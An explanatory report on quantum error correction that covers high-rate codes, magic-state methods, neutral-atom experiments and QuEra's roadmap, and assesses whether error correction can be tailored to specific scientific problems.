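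Trapped ions avoid the wiring problem, because lasers can connect any two ions in a chain. Tham, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes*, used a 40-ion IonQ machine to run five high-rate codes without changing the hardware. One of them stored four logical qubits in 18 data qubits, with error rates of 1% to 2% per logical qubit per round, compared with about 9% for a similar code on a superconducting chip. Several of the ion codes preserved information for about as long as a single unprotected ion does, so the encoding brought little or no net gain.

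Neutral atoms are another good match because the machine can move them next to each other when they need to interact. *Towards Ultra-High-Rate Quantum Error Correction with Reconfigurable Atom Arrays* (Zhao, Duckering and colleagues, 2026) describes a code designed for such machines that stores 580 logical qubits in 1,152 data atoms. The checks use another 576 atoms, bringing the total to about three atoms per logical qubit. The researchers, from QuEra, Harvard and MIT, include Andi Gu, who led Anthropic's work on circuit design.

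The code is also an example of codesign. The optical tools that move atoms work best when they shift whole rows or columns together, and an arbitrary rearrangement takes many such moves. The team chose movements that the hardware performs easily, then searched for codes whose checks need only those movements. Each rearrangement in these codes takes about two or three moves.

In simulations with a physical error rate of 0.1%, the logical error rate was about 3 in 100 billion per logical qubit per round. This is close to what large applications need, but the simulations left out errors that occur while atoms wait. Those errors could matter because the team estimates that a round of checks takes 8 to 13 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Google's chip. The researchers justify the omission on the grounds that atoms hold their information for a long time, and they expect faster movement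 of the atoms to shorten a round to 2 to 4 milliseconds.

Other groups have proposed still larger blocks. *Quantum error correction at ultra-low overhead* (2026) presents a code with 1,426 logical qubits in 2,844 data qubits and a predicted error rate of about 3 in 10 quadrillion. The rate is extrapolated because errors this rare would almost never appear in a direct simulation. For superconducting chips, *Rate-1/2 Quantum LDPC Codes for Multi-tier Superconducting Hardware* (2026) proposes codes whose checks follow from swapping quantum states between connected qubits, so the wiring can stay fixed. All these results come from calculation, so the ion experiment, with error rates of 1% or more, is a better guide to what high-rate codes have achieved on hardware so far.

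Computing with a shared block is also harder than storing information in it, because a gate meant for one logical qubit can be difficult to apply without involving the others. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) identifies this as the main challenge. *Efficient Logic with Ultra-High-Rate Quantum Codes* (Maskara, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which Lukin co-wrote, partly solves the problem by operating on whole groups of logical qubits at once. The method has a space overhead of about 2.5 times, so a working computer would need more than the three atoms per logical qubit that memory requires.

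### Gates that a code cannot perform directly

A quantum computer has to compute on logical qubits without decoding them, because decoding would expose the information to noise. The safest way to do this is with a transversal gate, which acts on each physical qubit in a block separately, or on matching pairs from two blocks. In the three-qubit code, for example, flipping all three qubits turns logical 0 into logical 1. If one of those flips fails, the block has a single error, which the code can correct. A gate between qubits in the same block could spread one fault to several of them.

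A universal set of gates can carry out any quantum computation to any desired accuracy. Bryan Eastin and Emanuel Knill proved in *Restrictions on Transversal Encoded Quantum Gate Sets* (2008) that no code that can detect an arbitrary error on any one of its qubits has a universal set of transversal gates, a result known as the Eastin–Knill theorem.

*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) gives an intuitive explanation. A universal gate set must allow arbitrarily small changes to a logical qubit. But a tiny transversal change consists of tiny changes to individual physical qubits, which the code detects as errors. If the code let these changes through as logical gates, it couldn't catch the same changes when noise caused them.

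Error-correcting codes usually handle the Clifford gates most easily. These include the Hadamard, the controlled-NOT and the phase gate S, which multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by i. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one other type of gate. The usual choice is the T gate, which multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by ω = e^(iπ/4), half the phase change of S.

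Even the Clifford gates are still difficult in practice. In *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) performed all three on distance-3 surface codes by merging, splitting and reshaping the grids. The average fidelity, a measure of how close a gate comes to the ideal one, was 85% for the Hadamard and 64% for the controlled-NOT. The procedure for measuring fidelity caused part of the shortfall.

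Magic states supply the missing gate. For the T gate, the magic state is

(|0⟩ + ω|1⟩)/√2

The machine prepares this state on a separate logical qubit and then uses it up in three steps:

1. It applies a controlled-NOT gate from the data qubit, in state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, to the magic qubit.
2. It measures the magic qubit. If the result is 0, the data qubit is left in a|0⟩ + ωb|1⟩, which is what a T gate would have produced.
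3. If the result is 1, the data qubit is in ωa|0⟩ + b|1⟩. An S gate turns this into ω(a|0⟩ + ωb|1⟩). The overall factor ω has no effect on any measurement, so the outcome is again a T gate.

Apart from the magic state, the procedure uses only Clifford gates and a measurement. The decoder must keep pace with the computation, because the machine needs a reliable measurement result before it can either apply the S gate or skip it.

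Preskill describes magic states as quantum software that the machine prepares, verifies, uses once and discards. A long algorithm can need billions of them, so researchers often measure the resources it needs by counting its T gates, or its Toffoli gates, which act on three qubits and also require magic states.

Freshly made magic states are too noisy to use directly. The older way to improve them is distillation, which turns many noisy states into fewer, better ones. A common version produces one good state from 15 noisy ones. *PureMagic* (2025) puts the requirement at 11 logical qubits working for 11 cycles, so delivering one state every cycle takes 121 logical qubits.

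Cultivation is a newer method that takes fewer resources. It starts with one magic state in a small code, checks it, gradually enlarges the code and starts again if a check fails. According to *PureMagic*, it needs only about as many physical qubits as one logical qubit. *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) demonstrated the checking step on real hardware. *Efficient magic state cultivation with lattice surgery* (Hirano, Toshio and colleagues, 2025) reached about three errors per million states in simulations at a physical error rate of 0.1%. That error rate suits a circuit with a few hundred thousand T gates, but an algorithm with billions of them would need more accurate states, which take more resources to make.

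### Error mitigation and discarded runs

Reports of progress in quantum computing often mention two other ways of dealing with errors, both easier today than full error correction.

Error mitigation leaves the errors in place and estimates what the average result would have been without them. Suppose the correct value is 1 and noise reduces the measured average to 0.80. The researchers double the noise on purpose and measure 0.64. A straight line through these two points, extended back to zero noise, gives 0.96, while an exponential curve gives 1.00. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how noise affects the result. Estimation also gets harder as circuits grow. In a circuit ten times longer, the same noise would shrink the average to about 0.11, and the team would need many more runs to distinguish it from random scatter.

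In post-selection, researchers use a code's checks to detect errors but don't repair them. They keep only the runs in which no check found a problem and discard the rest. This can make short experiments look very good, but few long runs survive. At one error per 1,000 gates, only about one run in 490 million completes 20,000 gates without an error.

Error correction repairs the state during the run, so a longer computation needs a moderately larger code instead of an exponentially growing number of attempts. Troyer and colleagues consider the other two methods useful additions to error correction. For example, cultivation discards faulty magic states before they touch the data, and restarting takes very few resources.

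Post-selection makes published error rates harder to compare. Lin and colleagues kept every run, while Tham and colleagues discarded runs in which an ion had left the states that represent 0 and 1. A large machine would have to reset the ion and continue. When Tham and colleagues simulated this, logical error rates were 10% to 17% higher, too small a difference to change their main result.

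## Neutral-atom quantum computers and their error-correction results

ASQC will test its codes on neutral-atom quantum computers. The project builds on an experiment by physicists at Harvard and MIT that used up to 448 atoms. Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues (2025) described it in the preprint *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer*, which *Nature* later published as *A fault-tolerant neutral-atom architecture for universal quantum computation*.

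### How the machine works

The Harvard machine starts with a cloud of several million cold rubidium atoms. Tightly focused laser beams, called optical tweezers, each pull one atom to their brightest point and hold it there. A tweezer catches an atom about 75% of the time. A camera shows which tweezers are empty, and a second, movable set carries atoms into them.

Each atom stores a qubit in two of its internal states. Atomic clocks use the same kind of states because magnetic fields barely affect them. A superposition of the two states lasts one to two seconds. Laser pulses of about 5 microseconds perform single-qubit gates.

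Two-qubit gates are harder, because uncharged atoms a few micrometres apart hardly affect each other. The machine makes them interact by briefly exciting them to a Rydberg state, in which the outermost electron is far from the nucleus. Two neighbouring atoms in Rydberg states would interact so strongly that the laser cannot excite both, an effect known as the Rydberg blockade. The laser excites only atoms in state 1, so the outcome depends on both qubits:

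- If both atoms are in state 0, nothing happens.
- If one atom is in state 1, it goes up to the Rydberg state and comes back.
- If both are in state 1, the blockade allows only one excitation, which the two atoms share.

The atoms finish in the states they started in, but the excitation changes the phases of the amplitudes, and the blockade makes the change for 11 different from the sum of two separate ones. The physicists shape the pulse so that, after some single-qubit corrections, only one of the four amplitudes changes:

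|11⟩ becomes −|11⟩

This is a controlled-Z gate. Applying a Hadamard gate to the second qubit before and after the controlled-Z turns it into the controlled-NOT that error-correcting codes need. Starting from |10⟩, for example, the first Hadamard gives (|10⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the controlled-Z changes the plus to a minus, and the second Hadamard gives |11⟩. The laser pulse lasts 270 nanoseconds and can act on 128 pairs of atoms at once.

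Different operations happen in different zones, so that working on some atoms does not disturb the others. The Rydberg lasers illuminate only the entangling zone. Idle qubits are kept in a storage zone about 50 micrometres away. Atoms measured in a readout zone scatter light that could ruin the stored qubits, so another laser shifts the stored atoms' energy levels until they no longer respond to that light. A reservoir holds spare atoms.

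Older machines measured a qubit by pushing atoms in one of the two states out of their tweezers. An empty tweezer could then mean either that the atom had been in that state or that it had been lost earlier. In the 448-atom experiment, a pattern of laser light pinned atoms in one state while tweezers moved those in the other state about 2 micrometres to the side. A camera image then showed each atom in one of two places, or in neither if it had been lost. The surviving atoms could also be reused.

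### Why movable atoms suit codes with distant connections

High-rate codes use checks between distant qubits. A neutral-atom machine can perform these checks without extra wiring by moving the atoms. *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026) adds that movement lets designers organise a computation more freely, because they can send data, measurements and replacement atoms to separate regions.

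The review *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026) uses a simple measure of how much distant connections can help:

f = kd²/n

In the ratio f = kd²/n, n is the number of data qubits, k the number of logical qubits and d the code distance. The surface code has one logical qubit in d² data qubits, so f = 1 at every size. Other codes whose checks connect only neighbours on a flat grid can have a somewhat higher f, but it cannot exceed a fixed limit at any size. IBM's code with 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits has distance 12, so f = 12. For the code by Zhao and colleagues with 580 logical qubits in 1,152 data atoms, f could be as high as 72.5, but it may be lower because the team has shown only that the distance is at most 12.

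Movement also simplifies gates between logical qubits. The machine can slide one block of atoms over another so that each atom sits next to its partner, then perform a transversal controlled-NOT gate with a few laser pulses. The usual method on a chip is lattice surgery, which merges two surface codes and reads the result from the checks along the join. Bluvstein and colleagues tried both on the same machine. The transversal gate had the lower error, and lattice surgery got worse much faster when the team added measurement errors to the data. A wrong check result can spoil lattice surgery directly, so a chip normally repeats the checks about d times per operation, where d is the code distance. The team found that transversal gates worked best with about three gates per round of checks.

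### Atom loss and slow operations

About half the errors in the Harvard experiment came from losing atoms. Moving the check atoms lost roughly 1% of them, stray gas in the vacuum chamber removed another 0.6%, and readout lost 0.3%.

Atoms are also lost during gates. *High-fidelity entangling gates and nonlocal circuits with neutral atoms* (2026) reports a two-qubit gate fidelity of 99.854%, a record for neutral atoms. Fidelity rises to 99.941% when the researchers discard the runs that lost an atom, so loss accounts for about 60% of the gate error.

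Once an atom is lost, later gates on it do nothing. The checks around the gap interfere with each other, and their results vary from round to round. Without information about the loss, a decoder treats these changes as a long series of errors. With that information, it can multiply neighbouring checks to form a larger check around the gap, which gives stable results again.

Knowing where an atom is missing also makes the loss easier to correct. A code of distance d can correct up to d − 1 losses at known locations but only (d − 1)/2 errors at unknown locations. At distance 5, that is four lost atoms or two errors at unknown locations.

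Slow operation is harder to fix. A round of checks in the Harvard experiment took 4.45 milliseconds, about 4,000 times as long as the 1.1 microseconds on Google's superconducting chip. Moving one group of check atoms away and bringing in the next took more than half of that time. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes the two technologies as complementary because atoms are easier to scale up, while superconducting qubits are faster and therefore better for long circuits. AWS has a stake in both, since it develops superconducting chips and plans to offer QuEra's next machine to its customers.

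Neutral-atom machines could be less than 4,000 times slower over a whole computation, because they need fewer rounds per gate. Bluvstein and colleagues estimate that they would be 10 to 20 times slower. They compare a 4-millisecond step that transfers logical qubits to fresh atoms with the 200 to 300 rounds that a large surface-code chip might need for the same work. But the team reached 4 milliseconds only in a calibration test without logical qubits. Its steps with logical qubits took 41.9 milliseconds, largely because desktop computers had to process the camera images. At that speed, the machine would be 140 to 210 times slower than the chip.

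How much this matters depends on how many gates can run in parallel. A billion gates run one after another, at 4 milliseconds each, would take 46 days. If 1,000 could run at a time, the same calculation would take a little over an hour.

### The 448-atom experiment

The main error-correction test compared surface codes of distance 3 and 5. The 25 data atoms of the larger code stayed in the entangling zone. For each round, the machine brought in a block of fresh check atoms, performed the gates and moved the block to storage. After four rounds, it measured all the atoms. The team tested the smaller code in each quarter of the same area and averaged the four results.

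The logical error rate was 1.33% ± 0.04% per round at distance 3 and 0.62% ± 0.03% at distance 5, giving a suppression factor of 2.14 ± 0.13, clearly above 1. The team discarded no runs to get this result. The factor depended heavily on the decoder. On the same data, it was 1.24 with a conventional decoder that ignored atom loss, 1.69 when that decoder took losses into account, and 2.14 when the team also used a learned decoder.

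In runs that lost no atoms, the logical error rate at distance 5 was close to 0.1% per round. This is about what the surface code's scaling rule predicts. At distance 5, the logical error rate is proportional to p³, where p is the physical error rate. If half of the physical errors are losses, removing them halves p, so the logical error rate should fall by a factor of eight, from 0.62% to 0.08%.

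The researchers saw no sign of the large bursts of errors that struck Google's chip about once an hour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the data came from 14,855 runs of about 18 milliseconds each, less than five minutes of computing in total. An event that happens once an hour would have had only about a 7% chance of appearing in that time.

Four rounds are also too few to show how the code would behave in a long computation. The team's simulations suggest that the suppression factor would fall by 9% to 17% in longer runs, to between 1.8 and 1.9, and that the machine would still operate below the threshold. A greater limitation is that the machine measured every group of check atoms only at the end. A long computation cannot work this way, because it would need a new group of atoms for every round and could not respond to errors along the way.

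Other tests on the machine addressed parts of that problem. In one, the team measured atoms during the computation, cooled and reset them, and used them again for up to 27 layers of operations. The memory of the control electronics set this limit, and the reservoir held just enough atoms for that many layers. Another test had 96 logical qubits active at once, in small distance-4 codes. The team also built precise single-qubit rotations from T gates. Many of these results relied on discarding runs. The team demonstrated the main components of a fault-tolerant computer but did not combine them in a useful calculation.

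Lower physical error rates would bring such a calculation closer. Bluvstein and colleagues expect that a set of improvements, mostly stronger lasers and better calibration, would raise the suppression factor to about 8. By the surface-code rule, a logical error rate of 1 in 10 billion per round would then take 721 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 5,617 at the present factor of 2.14. One of the improvements is to reduce the two-qubit gate error from about 0.5% to 0.15%. The record gate from 2026 has already reached that level, although not in an error-correction test.

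### Replacing atoms during a computation

An optical tweezer holds an atom for about a minute before a collision or other disturbance removes it. *Continuous operation of a coherent 3,000-qubit system* (Chiu, Trapp and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a separate machine, in which a Harvard and MIT team that includes Lukin and Greiner kept an array of more than 3,000 atoms full for over two hours.

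Two moving patterns of laser light carry cold atoms half a metre from the chamber where the machine collects them. Tweezers pick up atoms from this supply, and the machine cools them, sorts them and sets each one to state 0. It can prepare 15,000 sorted qubits a second. The main array has six groups of atoms, and the machine replaces the oldest group with a fresh one about every 80 milliseconds. More than 50 million atoms passed through the array in the longest run.

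The other atoms could hold superpositions while new qubits were being prepared nearby. Their coherence time, a measure of how long a superposition survives, was 1.09 seconds during this preparation and 1.34 seconds without it.

No quantum information lasted for two hours, though, because each atom's state was lost when the atom was discarded. Keeping the information would require error correction to transfer it from old atoms to new ones, and this machine performed neither error correction nor two-qubit gates. Chiu and colleagues estimate that supplying 15,000 new qubits a second would be enough to replace the atoms lost from a 10,000-atom computer. At their assumed speed of one layer of gates per millisecond, that rate would cover a loss of 0.15% of the atoms per layer.

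Atom Computing, a competitor of QuEra, and its collaborators have since combined atom replacement with error correction. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026) reports up to 90 rounds of checks on ytterbium atoms, with the check atoms measured in every round. The toric code is like a surface code with its opposite edges joined. These connections are awkward to wire on a flat chip but possible with movable atoms. Data atoms and check atoms swapped roles each round, so the machine could regularly cool every atom and replace any that were missing. Without resupply, the spare atoms ran out after about 15 rounds.

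Over runs of up to eight rounds, the error rate per round was 0.74% for a code with 16 data atoms and 0.56% for one with 32, a reduction by a factor of about 1.3. For longer runs with reloading, the researchers report only that the larger code was no worse. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a separate review from the similarly titled one cited earlier, says the experiment proved that errors fall as the system grows. That is true of the short runs but overstates the result for the longer ones. Neutral-atom experiments have achieved continuous operation and error rates clearly below the threshold, but not yet both together.

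### Magic states

A universal quantum computer also needs low-noise magic states. In *Experimental Demonstration of Logical Magic State Distillation* (2024), researchers used a neutral-atom computer to turn several noisy magic states into a less noisy one, with every state already encoded in a logical qubit. They used colour codes of distances 3 and 5. These codes are related to the surface code and can perform all the Clifford gates transversally, which is convenient because the distillation circuit consists mostly of Clifford gates.

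The output states were better than the input states at both distances, which showed that distillation can work on logical qubits even though their gates also introduce errors. The experiment did not show that a machine could produce magic states as quickly and accurately as a long algorithm needs.

### The simulated memory with one error per trillion

The lowest error rate associated with QuEra, Harvard and MIT comes from a simulation that Zhao and colleagues posted in April 2026. QuEra used the result in its June roadmap. Besides the code with 580 logical qubits, Zhao's team simulated one with 1,156 logical qubits in 2,304 data atoms and estimated its error rate at 1.3 in 10 trillion per logical qubit per round. The rate applies to storing information for one round of checks, not to performing a logical operation.

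The estimate is based on a single failure in 392 million simulated runs of 32 rounds each, so its uncertainty is large. Even the upper end of the team's range, 4.3 in 10 trillion, is still below one in a trillion. For the whole block, the estimate is one failure in about 6.7 billion rounds. At 10 milliseconds per round, the memory would keep all 1,156 logical qubits intact for about two years on average.

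That would require physical error rates of 0.1% and no errors while atoms wait. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the Harvard machines as they are now. With the 1.34-second coherence time that Chiu and colleagues measured, the chance of a phase flip during a 10-millisecond round is

(1 − e^(−0.010/1.34))/2 ≈ 0.37%

This is nearly four times the simulation's error rate for a single operation. Other neutral-atom systems have reached coherence times of 12.6 seconds, according to Bluvstein and colleagues, which would reduce the chance to 0.04%. The simulated performance is therefore a reasonable target for better hardware, but today's machines would not achieve it with the same code.

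### Comparison with superconducting chips and trapped ions

Trapped-ion machines have the lowest measured error rates. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) stored two logical qubits in 20 ions on Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios processor. Over 20 rounds of checks, the error rate was 0.0046% per logical qubit per round, about 135 times lower than in the Harvard experiment.

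| Machine | Codes compared | Error per round with the largest code | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, neutral atoms | Surface code, distances 3 and 5 | 0.62% | 2.14 times |
| Atom Computing, neutral atoms | Toric code, 16 and 32 data qubits | 0.56% | 1.3 times |
| Google, superconducting | Surface code, distances 3, 5 and 7 | 0.143% | 2.14 times per step |
| Quantinuum, trapped ions | 10 and 20 data qubits, distances 3 and 6 | 0.0046% | 4.5 times |

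The reductions are only roughly comparable because the codes differ. Quantinuum's distance-6 code can correct two errors, the same number as a distance-5 code. Its error rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002% to 0.011%. The team measured only one of the two kinds of logical error, the one it expected to be worse.

Much of the ions' advantage comes from better gates. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) reports a two-qubit gate error of 0.08% for Helios, about half that of the best neutral-atom gate. Also on Helios, Berthusen and colleagues measured an error of 0.028% for random Clifford operations on two logical qubits, compared with 0.12% on two unprotected ions. They discarded no runs for their memory or gate results.

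In October 2026, *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reported that larger surface codes had lower error rates on a superconducting IBM processor that customers can use over the internet. A month later, *Teleportation of Logical Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits* (2026) described moving the state of one logical qubit to another on a chip. Logical gates still lag behind memory. Lin and colleagues' controlled-NOT gate had a fidelity of 64%. In simulations, they found that halving all the physical error rates would make their three logical gates clearly better as the code grew.

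Neutral-atom arrays can hold far more qubits than Helios. Helios has 98 qubits, enough for only a few blocks of its 20-ion code, because each block needs extra ions for checks. Chiu's array held more than 3,000 atoms, and the team expects stronger lasers and better optics to allow tens of thousands. A larger machine lets ASQC test codes that would not fit on Helios, but higher error rates could hide small differences between codes.

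### QuEra's roadmap

QuEra plans to go from today's experiments to a commercial fault-tolerant computer by 2028. It announced the first machine, Libra, on 15 June 2026 and described a larger successor in a press release ten days later. The table shows the company's targets.

| | Libra | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Planned date | 2028, through Amazon's cloud | 2028 to 2029, at QuEra |
| Logical qubits | 256 | More than 1,000 |
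| Physical qubits | Just over 10,000 | More than 20,000 |
| Logical error rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit | About 40 | About 20 |

The ratio in the last row comes from dividing the figures above it. It is well above the ratio of two that QuEra highlights from the work of Zhao and colleagues, but that lower ratio counts only data atoms and applies only to memory.

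Even 40 atoms per logical qubit is ambitious. A surface code with 40 atoms could reach only distance 3, since distance 5 takes 49 physical qubits. QuEra is relying on high-rate codes instead, but no neutral-atom machine has yet run one below the threshold with thousands of atoms. Libra's target error rate is also about 6,000 times lower than the 0.62% in the Harvard experiment, although the comparison is inexact because Libra's rate is per operation and Harvard's is per round.

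Researchers' assessments support the field's direction more than its projected dates. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) concludes that neutral-atom machines have demonstrated most of the procedures a fault-tolerant computer needs. It calls logical gates with one error in a million, the level QuEra has promised for Libra, "the next frontier". The unsolved problems it lists include slow decoding and decoders that handle atom loss poorly. The review *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* says that going from tens of logical qubits to thousands still poses enormous challenges, and that computing with protected qubits needs much more work than storing them.

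Neither source includes an assessment of whether QuEra can deliver Libra in 2028. If it does, the machine will arrive before ASQC's three years end, and the team could test its later codes on about 20 times as many atoms as in the 2025 experiment.

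## Fitting error correction to a scientific problem

General-purpose error correction protects every logical qubit to the same standard, whatever the computer is calculating. Application-aware error correction concentrates on the errors that would change the answer to a particular problem and lets more of the others through. When errors are rare, their effect on an answer is roughly a sum over all the places where one could occur:

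expected error ≈ s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + …

Each p is the probability that an error occurs at one place and goes uncorrected. Each s is a sensitivity, or how much that error would change the answer.

General-purpose error correction is meant to make every p small. Hardware-aware error correction targets the errors that happen most often on a particular machine. In *Hardware-Aware Quantum Error Correction*, Jiang describes it as designing codes that suppress those errors. The decoder that used information about lost atoms in the Harvard experiment is an example. Application-aware error correction also accounts for s, which depends on the problem and the circuit.

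The two approaches can lead to different designs. Suppose a machine has ten phase flips for every bit flip, but a bit flip changes the answer 100 times as much. A hardware-aware designer would strengthen protection against phase flips, although bit flips do ten times as much damage overall. A good design needs both kinds of information. The idea of combining them predates ASQC and is the subject of Layden's MIT thesis, *Device- and application-adapted quantum error correction*.

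### The argument for it

The case for using AI in this way rests on four premises:

1. A scientific answer depends on a few quantities and not on every detail of the quantum state.
2. Many errors barely change those quantities.
3. An AI model can learn which errors matter from cases small enough to check on an ordinary computer.
4. What the model learns still holds for larger cases.

The first is usually true. Scientists want an energy or an average magnetisation, and a quantum computer could not give them the full state anyway. But the second doesn't follow from it. For example, the parity of 100 bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) is a single quantity, yet flipping any bit changes it.

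There is evidence that the second premise holds for some problems. In *Asymmetric quantum error correction efficiently tackles application-specific noise effects*, Yadav, Schuhmacher and Epping (2026) simulated an algorithm that assigns three flights to two airport gates to minimize passengers' walking time. Each of its six qubits represents one flight-gate pairing. When bit flips and phase flips were equally common, bit flips did more harm in every version of the circuit. A bit flip changes the assignment directly, whereas a phase flip just before the final measurement has no effect.

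The researchers then estimated how well different codes would protect the algorithm. They used a generalised form of Shor's code, which arranges its qubits in blocks. Five blocks of three qubits worked as well as five blocks of five but used 15 physical qubits instead of 25. The table applies their formulas to a physical error rate of 1% for each kind of flip.

| Blocks × qubits per block | Physical qubits | Logical bit flips | Logical phase flips |
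|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 (Shor's code) | 9 | 0.25% | 0.09% |
| 5 × 3 | 15 | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 0.10% | 0.005% |

The 15-qubit code lets through 30 times as many phase flips as the 25-qubit code, but only a quarter as many bit flips. In this family of codes, physical phase flips add up to logical bit flips, and a larger block has more qubits where a phase flip can occur. The extra ten qubits therefore protect against errors that this algorithm tolerates, but slightly weaken the protection against those it doesn't.

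This is one small problem, and Yadav and colleagues did not simulate the error-correction circuit, whose checks would add noise. They also found that the difference between the two kinds of error shrank when they built the circuit from controlled-NOT gates, because these gates pass phase flips from one qubit to another. Rewriting the circuit can therefore change the sensitivities.

The third premise looks plausible. A team can simulate a small version of the problem, insert one error at a time and record how much the answer changes. A circuit with 20 qubits and 500 layers of gates has 10,000 places for an error. Three kinds of error are possible at each place (a bit flip, a phase flip or both), which makes 30,000 single errors and about 450 million pairs. A model trained on a sample of these could predict the effects of the rest. Such a model would be most useful where theory offers no shortcut,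 since Yadav's team found its pattern by direct simulation, without training one.

### Why larger cases are the difficulty

The fourth premise is the weakest. A quantum computer is worth using on a problem only if ordinary computers can't solve it, so nobody can check the model's predictions in advance for the cases that matter most. Simulating noise exactly takes 4ⁿ numbers for n qubits, which is 4,096 for the six-qubit airport problem and about a trillion for 20 qubits.

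A pattern learned from 20 qubits could fail at 200. Larger problems usually need longer circuits, which give an error more time to spread. The physics can change too, because some materials have collective behaviour that doesn't appear in small samples. If the prediction is wrong, errors that the code was designed to let through would spoil the result, and the machine would report a plausible number with no warning.

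Researchers can still look for signs that a model's predictions are wrong by training it on problems with up to 16 qubits and checking whether it predicts the sensitivities at 20 qubits. They can also replace the circuit's difficult gates with Clifford gates so that an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit at large sizes, although errors may spread differently in the altered circuit.

A better test is to run the full-sized problem on the quantum computer twice, the second time with stronger protection for the supposedly unimportant qubits. If the answers differ by more than the statistical scatter, the model was wrong. This test needs no classical solution, but it needs the extra qubits that the tailored code was meant to save. A team could run it on a few representative cases and use the tailored code for the rest.

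### A short simulation and a long one

The fourth premise is safest when the circuit limits how far an error can spread. Suppose 1,000 qubits in a line represent the atoms of a magnetic material, and each layer of gates connects only neighbours. An error can spread by at most one qubit in each direction per layer. After ten layers, a scientist measures the qubit in the middle.

An error immediately after the last layer matters only if it strikes that qubit. One layer earlier, it could have struck any of three qubits, and before that any of five. Adding these up over ten layers gives

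1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100

An error could occur in 10,000 places (1,000 qubits after each of ten layers), but because of the circuit's layout, errors in 99% of them cannot affect the answer. This stays true however long the line is.

But the same limit makes the problem easy for an ordinary computer. The middle qubit depends on at most 21 qubits, whose roughly two million amplitudes fit on a laptop. A two-dimensional material is a better candidate. On a square grid, ten layers can connect the measured qubit to as many as 220 others, far too many to simulate by listing amplitudes. On a grid of 10,000 qubits, errors on the remaining 98% would still be harmless. Application-aware error correction has its best chance with problems like this, where errors have only local effects but the local region is too large for conventional calculation.

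Error correction is much harder to tailor to phase estimation, a standard method for finding the energy of a molecule. One group of qubits represents the molecule's electrons, and another reads out the energy as a binary number. The machine simulates the molecule for one unit of time, then two, then four, and each doubling adds one binary digit. Ten digits take 1,023 units of simulation, and 20 digits take about a million.

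The qubits that represent the molecule are used throughout the run, so an error on one has plenty of time to spread to the others. An error can also put the simulated molecule into a state with a different energy, and the rest of the run then measures that energy instead. *The Bitter Truth About Quantum Algorithms in the NISQ Era* (2020) suggests protecting only a circuit's important qubits, though it calls this idea an ad hoc hypothesis. It gives phase estimation as an example because most of the operations fall on a few qubits. This selective protection is unlikely to help much with a large molecule, where the busy qubits are the hundreds or more that represent the molecule.

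Scientists can repeat phase estimation and ignore the occasional outlier, so not every run has to succeed. But this relaxes the requirement for all errors equally, so a general-purpose code benefits as much as one fitted to the problem.

### What unequal protection saves

The simplest way to use sensitivities is to give larger codes to the logical qubits whose errors matter most. Suppose four logical qubits hold a binary number between 0 and 15, so that flipping them changes the number by 8, 4, 2 and 1 respectively. Each logical qubit has its own surface code, and raising the code's distance by two halves the qubit's error rate. If e is the error rate at distance 11, the rates at distances 9, 7 and 5 are 2e, 4e and 8e.

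With distances 11, 9, 7 and 5, the expected error in the number is

8 × e + 4 × 2e + 2 × 4e + 1 × 8e = 32e

The table compares this with other choices.

| Distances | Physical qubits | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 11, 11, 11 | 964 | 15e |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 644 | 30e |
| 11, 9, 7, 7 | 596 | 28e |
| 11, 9, 7, 5 | 548 | 32e |

Going from a uniform distance of 11 to the tailored distances saves 43% of the qubits but doubles the expected error. A uniform distance of 9 has about the same error as the tailored design, so it is the fair comparison, and the saving relative to it is 15%. If the tailored design must be at least as accurate as a uniform distance of 9, the best choice is distances of 11, 9, 7 and 7, and the saving falls to 7%.

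Misjudging which qubits matter would do more harm than this. If the order of importance were the reverse of what the designer believed, the distances 11, 9, 7 and 5 would give an expected error of 85e, nearly three times that of the uniform code.

The savings in physical qubits are modest because error correction already reduces errors so efficiently. In the earlier example, a machine with a suppression factor of 10 needed distance 21, or 881 physical qubits per logical qubit. If errors on one logical qubit are 1,000 times less harmful than the designer assumed, that qubit needs only distance 15, or 449 physical qubits, which is about half as many.

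### Published estimates

When a number is stored in more qubits, the effects of errors on individual qubits vary more widely, so there is more to gain from fitting error correction to each qubit. Klco and Savage (2021), in *Hierarchical Qubit Maps and Hierarchical Quantum Error Correction*, worked this out for simulations in nuclear and particle physics. Their main example uses eight logical qubits to hold the strength of a quantum field at one point. An error on the most important qubit affects the quantity of interest, the average squared field strength ⟨φ²⟩, about 13,000 times as much as an error on the least important one.

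They assumed a physical error rate of 0.1% and allowed an error in the answer of one part in 100,000 per round of checks. With equal protection, all eight logical qubits need distance 13, which takes 1,352 data qubits. The best unequal arrangement has distances from 15 down to 5 and takes 840 data qubits, 38% fewer. By the paper's formulas, the two designs have similar expected errors (0.76 and 0.94 parts in 100,000), so the comparison is reasonably fair.

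The highest estimated saving, about 60%, is for a looser target of one part in 1,000. Part of that saving comes from rounding, because code distances rise in steps of two. A uniform distance of 7 narrowly misses the target, so a uniform design has to use distance 9, which beats it by a factor of four. A tailored design that matched the accuracy of the distance-9 code would save roughly 40%. At very high precision, the estimated saving falls to about 20%.

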